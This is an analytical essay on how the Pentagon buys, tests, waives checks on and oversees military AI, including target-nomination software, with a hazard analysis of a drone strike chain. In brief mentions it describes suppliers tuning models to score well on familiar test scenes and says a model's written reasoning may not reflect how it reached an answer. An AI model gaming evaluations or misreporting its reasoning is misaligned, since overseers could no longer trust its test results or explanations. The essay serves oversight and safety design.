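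Under an escrow agreement, a neutral third party holds a copy of the supplier's code, model and training data, and releases it to the buyer if the supplier goes bankrupt or withdraws. The copy is another target for thieves and goes out of date unless the supplier updates it. It is also useless if the buyer's staff can't run it, so the buyer should have its staff rebuild the system from the copy before accepting delivery.

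An exit clause obliges the supplier to continue the service for a fixed period and help the customer move to another supplier. White House guidance from April 2025 tells agencies to address lock-in in their contracts and to encourage offers with portable data and models. The supplier may charge more for these terms, and the period has to be long enough to bring in a replacement. War on the Rocks puts a single security authorisation at 12 to 18 months, while the Pentagon gave itself about six to remove Claude. At that pace, a force that started looking on the day it broke with its supplier would spend six months to a year with neither the old system nor a replacement. The Pentagon had its longer list of suppliers within nine weeks, so it had probably begun approving them earlier, reused existing approvals or shortened the checks.

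## Testing, waivers and constant updates

Shortening the checks on a new model gets it to soldiers sooner, but the buyer knows less about how often it fails. Even a long test with no failures is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems.

### What a clean test shows

Suppose a targeting system and its operators complete 100 realistic test tasks without putting a civilian building on the strike list. The true rate of such failures could still be 2 per cent, because a system with that failure rate has about a 13 per cent chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

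The useful figure is therefore the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean test. If every task carries the same chance of failure, p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of n clean tasks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually look for the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 100 tasks without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 per cent, a result statisticians call the rule of three. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tasks with no failures, or about 4,700 with one. Even at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a target list as long as the one for the first day of the Iran campaign would contain about one civilian building.

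The result holds only for the conditions in the test. If 30 of the 3,000 tasks involve snow, the failure rate in snow could still be almost 10 per cent. Tasks that nearly repeat each other also add little evidence. If all the tasks use images of the same 30 towns, tasks from one town will tend to succeed or fail together, and the test may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tasks would.

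Updating a model makes its earlier test results less reliable because the testers examined a different version. Retraining it on pictures of snow, for example, changes parameters that it also uses in the desert, so it may perform worse there. Moving the old version to a new theatre also makes the results less reliable, because the data it receives there differs from the data it was trained and tested on (distribution shift).

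An enemy who adapts breaks the assumption that trials are independent. Suppose a flaw appears in one ordinary scene in 5,000. A test of 3,000 scenes has a 55 per cent chance of missing it, and in ordinary use it would rarely matter. But an enemy who learns what triggers it can reproduce it at every site. To look for such flaws, a force needs red-teaming, in which a friendly team tries to make the system fail. Red-teaming produces a list of weaknesses rather than a failure rate.

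### The cut to the operational test office

The armed services run most of their own tests. The operational test office approves the test plans for major programmes and judges whether the testing was adequate, so it is a check on services that want their weapons to pass.

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office to shrink to 30 civilian and 15 military posts, and to lose its contractors within seven days. His reasons, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), were that an internal review had found redundant functions that the law did not require, and that the change would save more than $300 million a year.

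The Pentagon carried out the order. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows 30 authorised civilian posts in June 2025 and 45 by January 2026. The initial cut to 30 was roughly two-thirds to three-quarters, depending on the starting figure. GAO counted 126 authorised posts before the order, but Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) notes that only 106 were filled, and the posts in GAO's own breakdown by unit add up to 89.

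Staffing recovered unevenly. By January 2026, the cyber assessment team had nine of its ten original posts, while the land warfare team had five of its 19. The office had also closed its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026).

The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year. Some programmes left its oversight because they had finished testing or the Pentagon had cancelled them, but the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The number of programmes per authorised civilian post still rose from about two to almost four.

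Staff told GAO that they now covered weapons outside their expertise and that the office had too few people who understood electronic warfare. That shortage matters for drones and other systems that can fail when an enemy jams their links. Ending a support contract also disrupted the staff's access to test data for about two months. GAO concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity, but found that the changes had also streamlined some processes. It did not identify any weapon that had reached troops with a fault the office would have caught before the cuts.

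Congress responded in the 2026 defence authorisation act by requiring the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties. In a letter that Senator Warren's office (2026) released in August, members of the armed services committees argued that the Pentagon was not meeting this requirement. A congressionally ordered report on the effects of the cuts was still overdue in May.

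### The 30-day target and the Barrier Removal Board

On 9 January 2026, Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. It directs the CDAO to arrange for suppliers' latest models to reach the force within 30 days of public release. Buyers must treat this as a primary criterion when they choose models. The same 30-day goal applies to every use, whether a model drafts supply requests or helps to select targets.

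The strategy also lists testing, certification and security approval among the possible "blockers" to fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

By law, the operational test office must approve test plans for major weapons programmes, and the board cannot waive this requirement. However, many AI systems reach the military as software updates or through the "middle tier of acquisition", a faster route for prototypes that lies outside the office's formal mandate. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, and its staff warned GAO that the services could use this route to avoid testing. Much of the testing of military AI therefore probably depends on rules that the board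 can waive.

It is unclear which test requirements the board has waived, or how often new models have arrived within 30 days. War on the Rocks credits the strategy with removing barriers that should have gone long ago. It also reports that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline to demonstrate seven priority projects, which include AI agents for battle management.

Thirty days may be enough for a useful test. A team that can run 100 realistic tasks a day would complete 3,000 if everything was ready on the first day. Testers could also start before the public release. A US government centre has completed about 40 evaluations of commercial models, some of them unreleased, according to Mediafax's Romanian report *SUA vor testa modelele AI înainte de lansare*. Those evaluations concern dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, so they don't show how well a model performs a military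 task.

In March 2026 the Pentagon invited companies to build a system that would test each new model on release. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a design that compares people alone, AI alone and the two together, and that simulates failing networks and hostile prompts. The comparison would show whether operators catch the model's errors or adopt them. Until such a system works, the Pentagon relies heavily on suppliers' own benchmarks.

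### The June memorandum and the assessment team

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, directs agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay" and to put rigorous testing in place. It also requires them to ensure that no company can materially modify a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This matters for testing because an unannounced update would replace the version that testers had examined.

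The memorandum required the Pentagon to revise its directive on autonomous weapons by early September. By the same time, officials had to produce a plan for computing resources that should include an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. By early October, the Pentagon (through the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence had to submit standard methods for testing AI. It is unclear whether they met these deadlines, and some of the documents may be classified.

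War on the Rocks says this memorandum sets a one-month deadline for fielding new models, but the text contains no such deadline. The 30-day target comes from the January strategy. The commentary's stronger criticism is that the memorandum assigns the job of writing test methods but names no office to carry out the tests and provides no money for them.

It also sets a standard that testing can't fully confirm, because its definition of robustness includes maintaining performance "outside intended operating conditions". Testers can try some unfamiliar conditions, but the rule of three offers no assurance about the ones they don't try.

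Congress had already ordered a slower effort in Section 1533 of the 2026 defence authorisation act, which creates a team under the CDAO to assess AI models across the Pentagon. The team was due by June 2026, and its framework for performance standards, testing and security is due by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) adds that the team must assess major AI systems by 2028 and will close by 2030. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has set up the team.

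A supplier that releases a model every three months will have released about six between the passage of the act and the deadline for the framework. Findings about one version will soon be out of date, but the framework can still be useful if it sets out how to test any model. The CDAO has a conflict of interest, because the January strategy requires it to report each month on how fast it deploys AI. It may also lack the staff for the job. It had filled only three of the ten posts in its responsible-AI division by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

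### What delay costs

Suppose a base faces 20 attack drones a week. Its current software misses 10 per cent of them, and a new version would miss 5 per cent. If approving the new version takes a year, about 52 drones will get through that it would have stopped. Those drones also kill people, but no investigator will attribute the deaths to the approval process.

Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the new version has a hidden fault and misses half of all drones. If the crew notices within a week and restores the old version, the fault lets through about eight extra drones. Averaged over both possibilities, releasing the update at once stops about 46 more drones over the year than waiting. There is therefore a strong case for releasing even a risky update at once, as long as someone notices the fault.

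If nobody notices the fault for a year, it lets through about 416 extra drones, and the average advantage of releasing immediately falls from 46 drones to about five. A crew would probably notice an air-defence fault quickly, because the drones that get through explode. An error in a strike list is harder to notice, because a civilian building on the list looks like any other target. The wrong record for the school in Minab lasted for years.

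Real approvals can take longer than the year in this example. A single security authorisation can take up to 18 months, according to War on the Rocks. That pace suits systems that rarely change. If a drone's model needed full authorisation each time developers retrained it on newly painted trucks, the enemy could benefit from a single repainting for more than a year. Old software may also keep security flaws that its maker has fixed in newer versions. Hegseth made the general argument in November 2025, when he said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

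The argument for faster security approvals doesn't justify weaker operational testing. Security officials such as Chiulli, who wrote the NGC2 memo, decide whether software may run on a network, so cutting the operational test office doesn't shorten the wait for their approval. Congress has tried to shorten that wait by writing two practices into law. Continuous authorisation replaces occasional large reviews with constant checks, and under reciprocity one service accepts another's approval. War on the Rocks calls reciprocity largely aspirational so far.

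Testing is also not the main reason that large programmes are late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) reports that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first capability. GAO says the problems that testing uncovers, which programme officials often blame for delays, usually reflect plans that were unrealistic from the start. Skipping tests would not fix immature technology. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes had such technology when they entered the middle-tier route, which is meant to take no more than five years.

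GAO's 2025 review recommends involving testers earlier. It compared the Pentagon's policies with four practices of leading companies. These companies involve testers when they first plan a product, test in repeated cycles, use digital twins (computer models that engineers update to match the real product) and collect user feedback throughout. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent purchases included some of these practices, but its policies for major programmes and the middle tier, which account for most weapons spending, largely did not.

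GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the services fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. The rejected recommendation called for the Navy's testers to set up a formal process for users' feedback. All 13 were still open in March 2026, with planned completion dates from the end of 2026 to January 2028. In November 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to modernise its test facilities and reduce test oversight. GAO had finished its analysis by then and did not assess the order.

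### Whether a force can have both speed and evidence

A force can release an update in stages. The new version first runs alongside the old one without affecting any decision, then one headquarters uses it, then several. Each stage produces evidence from real work, but only if someone checks whether the new version was right. At ten minutes each, 3,000 checks would take 500 hours, or a little over six working days for ten analysts. If eight suppliers each release four models a year and every release needs that many checks, the work would occupy about nine full-time analysts.

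That is a small demand on a department the size of the Pentagon, and it suggests that the department can release updates quickly and still gather evidence for one task in one set of conditions. Ten sets of conditions would take about 90 analysts. A staged release also can't show how an enemy will respond, because an enemy who has found a flaw may wait to exploit it until every unit uses the new version.

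Testers can save time by matching the new test to what has changed, since some results from the old version remain useful. The larger the change, the fewer of those results still apply.

| Change | What the old results still show | What to test again |
|---|---|---|
| New screen layout | The model's error rates | Whether operators still catch its errors |
| Repair to the surrounding software | The model's error rates, if its outputs are the same | Permissions, data formats and behaviour when links fail |
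| New alert threshold | How the model scores each image | Missed targets and false alerts |
| Retraining on new images | How the old version performed, as a comparison | The old conditions as well as the new ones |
| New theatre or sensor | That the software runs | Error rates in the new conditions |
| New foundation model | Very little | Every task for which the force will use it |

Testers can run the old and retrained versions of a detector on the same 3,000 recorded scenes. If the outputs differ on 60, people need to examine only those 60, because the testers already know the right answers for the rest. This works less well for language models, which may word the same answer differently each time. A supplier can also adjust its model to do well on scenes it has seen before, so testers need a new, secret set for each release. In March 2026, the Pentagon asked for tests that resist such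 gaming, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*.

The Pentagon already uses a similar rule for counter-drone weapons. The services repeat a weapons safety review only if a "material change creates a new risk", according to an official release reproduced in the St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials may also grant temporary approvals when tests indicate that the risk is low or manageable. This could save months without discarding evidence. Whether it does depends on who decides that a change is material, because a supplier may describe a retrained model as a minor update.

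Continuous monitoring can catch faults that the test missed. Software can easily track signs such as a sudden rise in alerts or in recommendations that operators reject, but it cannot count wrong recommendations unless someone finds out what was at the location. A force could have analysts check a random sample of 200 recommendations a day. If an update raised the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, they would find about one failure a day instead of one every five days, and would probably recognise the change within a week or two. Meanwhile, the system would continue to make errors outside the sample.

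Rollback, or restoring the previous version, limits how long a known fault can do harm. The old version must still be available and work with the current data, and the crew must remember how to use it. Rollback can also bring back any security flaw that the update fixed. To find the right version, engineers need a record of what was running and when. A Pentagon instruction that took effect in September 2026 requires a related record of the models, versions and important datasets that developers use to write or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*.

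These methods work best where mistakes show up quickly and people can undo them. A model that orders spare parts could reasonably reach a few units within 30 days, because staff will notice a wrong delivery and can send it back. For a model that helps build strike lists, most of the evidence has to come before the first real use. The new version could run alongside the old one until the checks are finished, even if that takes more than 30 days.

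The Pentagon's newest plans rely more on evidence of how systems perform in use. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes the leaders of Project Agincourt, the Pentagon's effort to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, who wrote in October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale". Combat can expose faults that no test range would. But nobody can calculate a failure rate unless someone records both the failures and the number of attempts, and a commander who wants more of a weapon has little reason to look for its mistakes. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* reports that a Senate proposal for 2027 would give a new robotics command its own authority over operational testing. The command could test its weapons sooner, but it would be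 judging systems that it had an interest in fielding.

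## Oversight, secrecy and learning from failure

A command that judges its own weapons can still improve them if people report failures and someone has to act on the reports. Removing a weakness takes five steps: someone notices it, someone reports it, an investigator finds the cause, whoever controls the system corrects it, and someone checks that the correction worked. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, about 59 per cent of weaknesses are removed (0.9⁵). If one of the steps succeeds only half the time, the share falls to about a third.

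The process failed at correction for the Patriot's identification equipment, at reporting for the Minab school and at checking for FEMA's damage model.

### Secrecy and careers

An analyst who sees a detector fail over a secret site may not be allowed to show the picture to the engineer who built the detector. Suppliers also keep secrets from the armed forces. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an Air Force official told GAO that companies disclose too little about the data and algorithms behind their proprietary models. A Marine Corps official said the Pentagon's tools for checking AI were not available on classified systems, where much of the targeting work takes place.

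Secrecy also hinders auditors. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of DoD Processes and Procedures for Addressing Information Requests* (2025) recommended that the Pentagon and GAO agree on how to handle requests for highly sensitive information, and the Pentagon accepted.

A force can often share the cause of a failure without revealing the operation. For example, it could report that remarks in the analysts' tool do not reach the target database. This reveals no target, source or weapon, and anyone who runs a similar database could check it for the same fault. Engineers may still need the original picture, so the full record has to go to a few people with the right clearance. An enemy who obtained even the short version could exploit the fault, which is a good reason to restrict that version until the repair is complete. This is a weaker reason to withhold the Minab report, because other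 commands may be relying on equally old records.

Career pressures also discourage reporting. Sullivan (2026), in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, describes pressure on commanders and analysts to call a decision correct because admitting doubt is unwelcome. Sullivan teaches law at West Point and wrote the article for Lawfare in his own name. He also notes that under the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, exercises that don't "meaningfully incorporate" AI face a funding review. A unit that stops using software it finds unreliable may therefore have to defend its budget, which it could avoid by continuing to use the software and saying nothing.

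Congress relies on the Pentagon's own reports and required about 1,400 of them in 2020, up from 500 in 2000. Under Secretary Emil Michael said AI could draft one in five hours instead of 200 (Fortune, 2026). This could get information to Congress sooner. But some of those 200 hours presumably went into finding out what had happened, and a model that drafts from papers an official has loaded will not reveal a problem those papers leave out.

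### The GAO review of October 2026

In 2022 the Pentagon set itself 64 tasks under "Responsible AI", its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. They included developing tools and appointing a responsible-AI lead in each military service or agency. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examined the department's progress. Military Times reports that 29 tasks were still incomplete in April 2026. The count gives trivial and vital tasks equal weight, so it is only a rough measure of how much protection is missing.

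The CDAO writes the guidance and the components apply it. Seven of the ten posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division were vacant, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill them while the office was restructuring. That left only three people to build trust through rigorous testing and monitoring while removing policy barriers to adoption.

A working council lets the components compare problems. It did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, because the division was busy with other work, including guidance on generative AI. Officials from four components told GAO that during those months they had difficulties that others could have helped them with. The council has resumed its meetings, but it has no charter setting its members' duties or how often it must meet.

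Responsibility for AI has also moved repeatedly. In November 2024 the DoD Inspector General found that the CDAO's role was unclear to the rest of the department because key documents defining it were still drafts. In August 2025 the Pentagon moved supervision of the CDAO from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could bury the office's work. Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the office could now deliver faster. He may be right about delivery, but the council failed because nobody had time to organise its meetings. *Under new management* (Williams, 2026) reports that Hegseth then created a separate manager for unmanned systems. After each move, someone who wants an old problem fixed may have to find out again who is in charge of it.

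### What ten projects can show

GAO also surveyed ten components about one AI project each, including projects on automatic target recognition and AI agents. Most had taken at least first steps to follow the Pentagon's six responsible-AI tenets, which include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. Six officials said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. This is mildly reassuring, since a team that finds no risks may not have looked for them.

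More worryingly, four officials said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that some projects were at an early stage, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. A team's uncertainty about monitoring is less alarming when its system is years from use.

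GAO says its results cannot be generalised to all 378 AI uses that the Pentagon reported in February 2026. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, a result of four out of ten would be consistent with a true share of about 12 to 74 per cent, or roughly 45 to 280 of the 378. The survey therefore shows that some projects lack such requirements, but not how many do. The officials were also describing their own projects, which probably made their answers more favourable.

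The tenets come from a memo, which Czyz pointed out is weaker than a department instruction. The Pentagon's September 2026 instruction on software development is stricter. It requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to safety-critical software, according to MeriTalk. A programmer who uses AI to write such code therefore has a firmer duty to check it than the tenets place on a team building a target recogniser.

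The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations, to give the council a charter and to address the division's staffing. It had done neither by 22 October, but that was only eight days after publication. Its record on older recommendations is a better guide to whether it will. GAO's 2023 recommendations on defining and identifying the AI workforce are still open, and GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the Pentagon to carry them out. Legis1 reports that in about a year the Pentagon implemented 17 of the 79 recommendations that GAO had marked as priorities for it.

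### The gap in Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its main rule on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and that developers test weapons realistically. Many autonomous weapons also need senior officials' approval before development and again before fielding. Some are exempt from that approval, including human-supervised systems that defend a base or ship from sudden attack.

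The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, but not decision-support systems, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out. A drone that chooses one truck may therefore need two senior reviews, while software that proposes 1,000 buildings needs none under this rule. The law of war and the military's targeting procedures still apply to those buildings. The gap exists because the directive assumes that a person will catch the software's mistakes, which is hard to rely on if that person has 72 seconds per target.

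Rosen and Anderson-Samways would extend the directive to decision-support software and require a legal review of that software as a "means or method of warfare". They also want the Pentagon to keep logs and the model's written reasoning, so that investigators can reconstruct how the system reached a recommendation. Logs would help, but a language model's written reasoning does not always reflect what produced its answer.

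Extending senior review to all tools that support decisions would include maps and spreadsheets, and senior officials can't review them all. A narrower rule could cover software that nominates, ranks or identifies targets. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the existing definitions. The revision due in September under the June presidential memorandum does not appear to be public.

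The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing the change. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report, a new chapter foresees systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. It says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not provide them.

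The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This reply is compatible with the new chapter, because the reply describes current practice and the chapter is about the future. The doctrine is unclassified, but the newest public edition dates from 2018, so outside experts can't check the rest of the text for other gaps.

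### Who pays for a mistake

A company whose product fails can lose customers, face a lawsuit or draw a regulator's attention. Sullivan argues that these pressures are weak in military AI. Taxpayers pay for a failed purchase, and civilians near the target suffer much of the harm from a wrong strike. Secrecy keeps outsiders from learning how often the system fails.

He adds that even accurate targeting software can shift harm onto civilians. He writes that Israel went from identifying 50 targets a year in Gaza to 100 a day. Under international law, militaries must weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage separately for each strike. If software finds 1,000 targets and each strike is expected to kill one civilian, every strike may be lawful. Together, though, they would kill 1,000 civilians, compared with ten if the software had found only ten targets.

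The aftermath of the Vincennes shootdown supports his point about the courts. Relatives of the airliner's passengers sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case, largely because US law bars claims arising from combat. In 1996, eight years after the shootdown, the United States agreed to pay the victims' families $61.8 million to settle a case Iran had brought at the International Court of Justice, without admitting liability. The payment gave the system's makers no reason to redesign the display.

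Civilian markets are less reliable than the contrast suggests, since a factory can also leave its neighbours to bear the harm from its pollution. Armed forces also correct some mistakes quickly. Sullivan cites Ukraine's "Test in Ukraine" programme as a way for foreign firms to pass risks to Ukrainian soldiers and civilians, but the programme also gives those firms combat feedback almost at once, so they will probably soon modify a drone that misses Russian trucks. Soldiers have every reason to complain to the maker of a drone that fails, whereas the parents of a child killed by a mistaken strike have no way to report the error within the system that chose the target. Correction is therefore missing mainly for errors that harm people outside the force.

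Civilian-protection staff are supposed to fill this gap by warning planners about civilians and investigating strikes afterwards. In August 2022, a year after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, the Pentagon published a plan to place such specialists in its commands and create a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence. In March 2025 the Washington Post reported that the Pentagon planned to close the centre and the policy office that deals with civilian harm. Congress had written the centre into law in 2022, so the Pentagon could cut its staff more easily than abolish it.

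These cuts were part of a much larger reduction. The Pentagon eliminated about 78,000 of its 793,000 civilian posts in 2025, and GAO found that it had no plan to review the effects, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds*. Those figures include mechanics and accountants, so they can't show how much civilian protection suffered. The Joint Staff says the April doctrine puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm. But without specialists, the work of applying it falls to officers who are also under pressure to produce targets.

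### What submariners and pilots learned

The military has sometimes learned from failure despite secrecy and a lack of lawsuits. The submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep dive in April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. Investigators thought a pipe joint had probably failed and flooded the engine room, although some later analysts blame an electrical fault. The shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's roughly 3,000 brazed joints and found about 14 per cent below standard. If the others were similar, about 400 joints were defective when the Thresher went to sea.

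The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a programme that covers only a submarine's ability to keep water out and return to the surface. Each covered part needs verifiable evidence, such as a test record, that the work was done properly. The officials who set the technical standards are separate from the manager who has to deliver the submarine on time. Auditors check both, and a submarine without certification cannot dive normally.

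From 1915 to 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one at sea, the USS Scorpion in 1968, which its safety programme, SUBSAFE, had not certified. Better designs and nuclear propulsion may explain some of the improvement. The programme's paperwork can be falsified. In 2021 a metallurgist at a Navy supplier pleaded guilty to fraud after decades of faking strength tests on steel for submarine hulls. Her employer learned of it when a colleague noticed altered records.

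Aviation learned to share reports of near misses after a fatal crash. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly escaped the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. In 1976 the US government set up a national system for reporting near misses. The space agency NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, runs the system and removes names from the reports. The aviation regulator normally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly.

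The US Air Force gets a similar result by holding two investigations after a serious crash. The safety investigation promises witnesses confidentiality, and commanders can't use their statements to discipline them. The other investigation collects its own evidence for the public, the courts and any disciplinary action. Secrecy helps here because witnesses are more candid, and the people who can fix the aircraft still learn what happened.

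Military aviation is an imperfect model. A national commission reported in 2020 that more than 6,000 mishaps had killed 198 people between 2013 and 2018, and criticised how the services collected and shared safety data. Both fields also have an advantage over targeting, because a crash or a sinking is obvious and kills the force's own people. Commanders may never hear of a mistaken strike, and it does not harm the staff who approved it.

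Targeting software also changes far more often than a submarine's hull, so a certificate for one version is soon out of date. But an independent official could still have the power to refuse a release, and analysts could still report near misses through a confidential system. The motive to prevent failures is the hardest part to copy, so people whose job is to look for civilian harm matter more in targeting than on a submarine.

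### Britain and China

In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's "safety case", a document meant to identify its dangers, had become a paperwork exercise. The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The government then created the Military Aviation Authority, a regulator separate from the people who operate and buy military aircraft.

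The Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. It applies to AI across defence, not only in weapons, so it covers decision-support software that the American Directive 3000.09 leaves out. Parts of the ministry must appoint senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams must assess risks throughout a system's life. However, the rules are internal policy and can become a paperwork exercise if nobody outside the project has the time and authority to challenge the assessment.

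The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes how these senior officers are putting the policy into practice, but it is the ministry's account of its own work. Britain appears to have no public, independent count of vacant posts and unfinished tasks comparable to GAO's, so its stronger rules are not evidence of safer systems.

Chinese military writers describe many of the same weaknesses. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, reviews dozens of Chinese-language journal articles published from 2017 to 2022. The writers, who included military officers and defence researchers, worried about poor data, vulnerable networks, inadequate testing and whether commanders could trust AI's recommendations. The articles predate much of the recent progress in language models, and some writers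 may have stressed problems to win funding.

The articles show that Chinese experts notice such problems and can discuss them in print, at least in general terms. But the articles can't show whether an officer in a Chinese command can report that a particular system has failed, or whether anyone would then fix it. China has no public equivalent of GAO to investigate either question.

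## How designers and defenders can change the weaknesses

Engineers use hazard analysis to look for possible causes of failure before anyone is harmed, while they can still change the design. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed a form of it called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Older methods focus mainly on how each part could break. The *STPA Primer* explains that STPA also covers accidents in which every part works as specified but the parts interact dangerously.

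The standard example is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999 even though its legs, sensors and software all worked as designed. The most likely explanation is that the legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the touchdown sensors registered this as a landing. A diagram by Thomas (2024), Leveson's co-author, shows the computer with a false record that the craft was on the ground. The computer then shut off the engines 40 metres up, according to slides published by INCOSE, a systems engineers' association.

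### A hazard analysis of a targeting system

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps. Analysts name the losses they want to prevent, diagram who controls what and what feedback each controller receives, list the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could happen.

Suppose an army buys software that watches drone video and nominates vehicles for attack. A reviewer approves or rejects each nomination, and a strike cell fires a missile at the approved vehicles. The army wants to prevent two losses. The missile could kill civilians or friendly troops, or an enemy launcher could survive and fire. If the analysis counted only the first loss, the safest design would be one that never nominates anything. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) points out that engineers have traditionally used STPA where people agree on what is unsafe, such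 as an aircraft crash. Here a commander and a civilian-protection officer may weigh the two losses differently, so someone has to decide how to weigh them before the analysis can guide the design.

In the drawing, commands run down from the commander to the reviewer, the strike cell and the missile, and feedback runs up. The drawing should also include the supplier that updates the model and the staff who record where friendly units are, because their decisions change what the reviewer sees. Drawing the arrows can reveal a flaw. For example, if no arrow runs from the missile to the reviewer, the reviewer can't tell whether there is still time to cancel.

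The analysts then go through each command and ask how it could be unsafe.

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Given wrongly | The reviewer approves an attack on a bus | The screen shows a cropped picture without the windows |
| Withheld | Nobody cancels when the vehicle enters a village | The reviewer has moved to the next nomination, and the strike cell has no video |
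| Mistimed | The strike cell fires after the vehicle has left | The screen doesn't show that the position is two minutes old |
| Stopped too soon | The drone stops tracking before the missile arrives | Approval frees the drone for another task |
| Continued too long | The software keeps nominating vehicles from frozen video | It treats a repeated frame as a new one |

In the case of the late shot, the detector was right about the vehicle, the reviewer was right to approve it, and the missile flew to the correct coordinates. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists causes involving human operators, such as missing or delayed feedback, a mistaken idea of how the system behaves, and errors in written procedures. The reviewer may have thought the position on the screen was live. Removing the delay would help more than training reviewers to remember it.

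The size of the permissible delay follows from the equipment. If the missile's seeker can find a vehicle within 100 metres of the expected position, and a truck drives at 20 metres a second, the position can be at most five seconds old when the seeker starts looking. The analysis can therefore end in requirements that someone can test:

- The drone tracks the vehicle until impact and sends the missile a new position at least every five seconds.
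- If the updates stop, the missile turns away to an empty area that the crew chose before launch.
- The reviewer can cancel until ten seconds before impact, and the missile confirms that it has received the cancellation.
- The software stops nominating vehicles when the video freezes or the positions of friendly units are more than two minutes old.
- The approval button works only after the reviewer has seen the whole vehicle and ten seconds of video.

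A requirement is easier to test when it specifies behaviour that a tester can observe. If a missile must turn away when it loses its link, a tester can cut the link in a hundred trials and count how often the missile turns away. A requirement such as "The system shall minimise civilian harm" can't be tested this way because it doesn't specify what to count.

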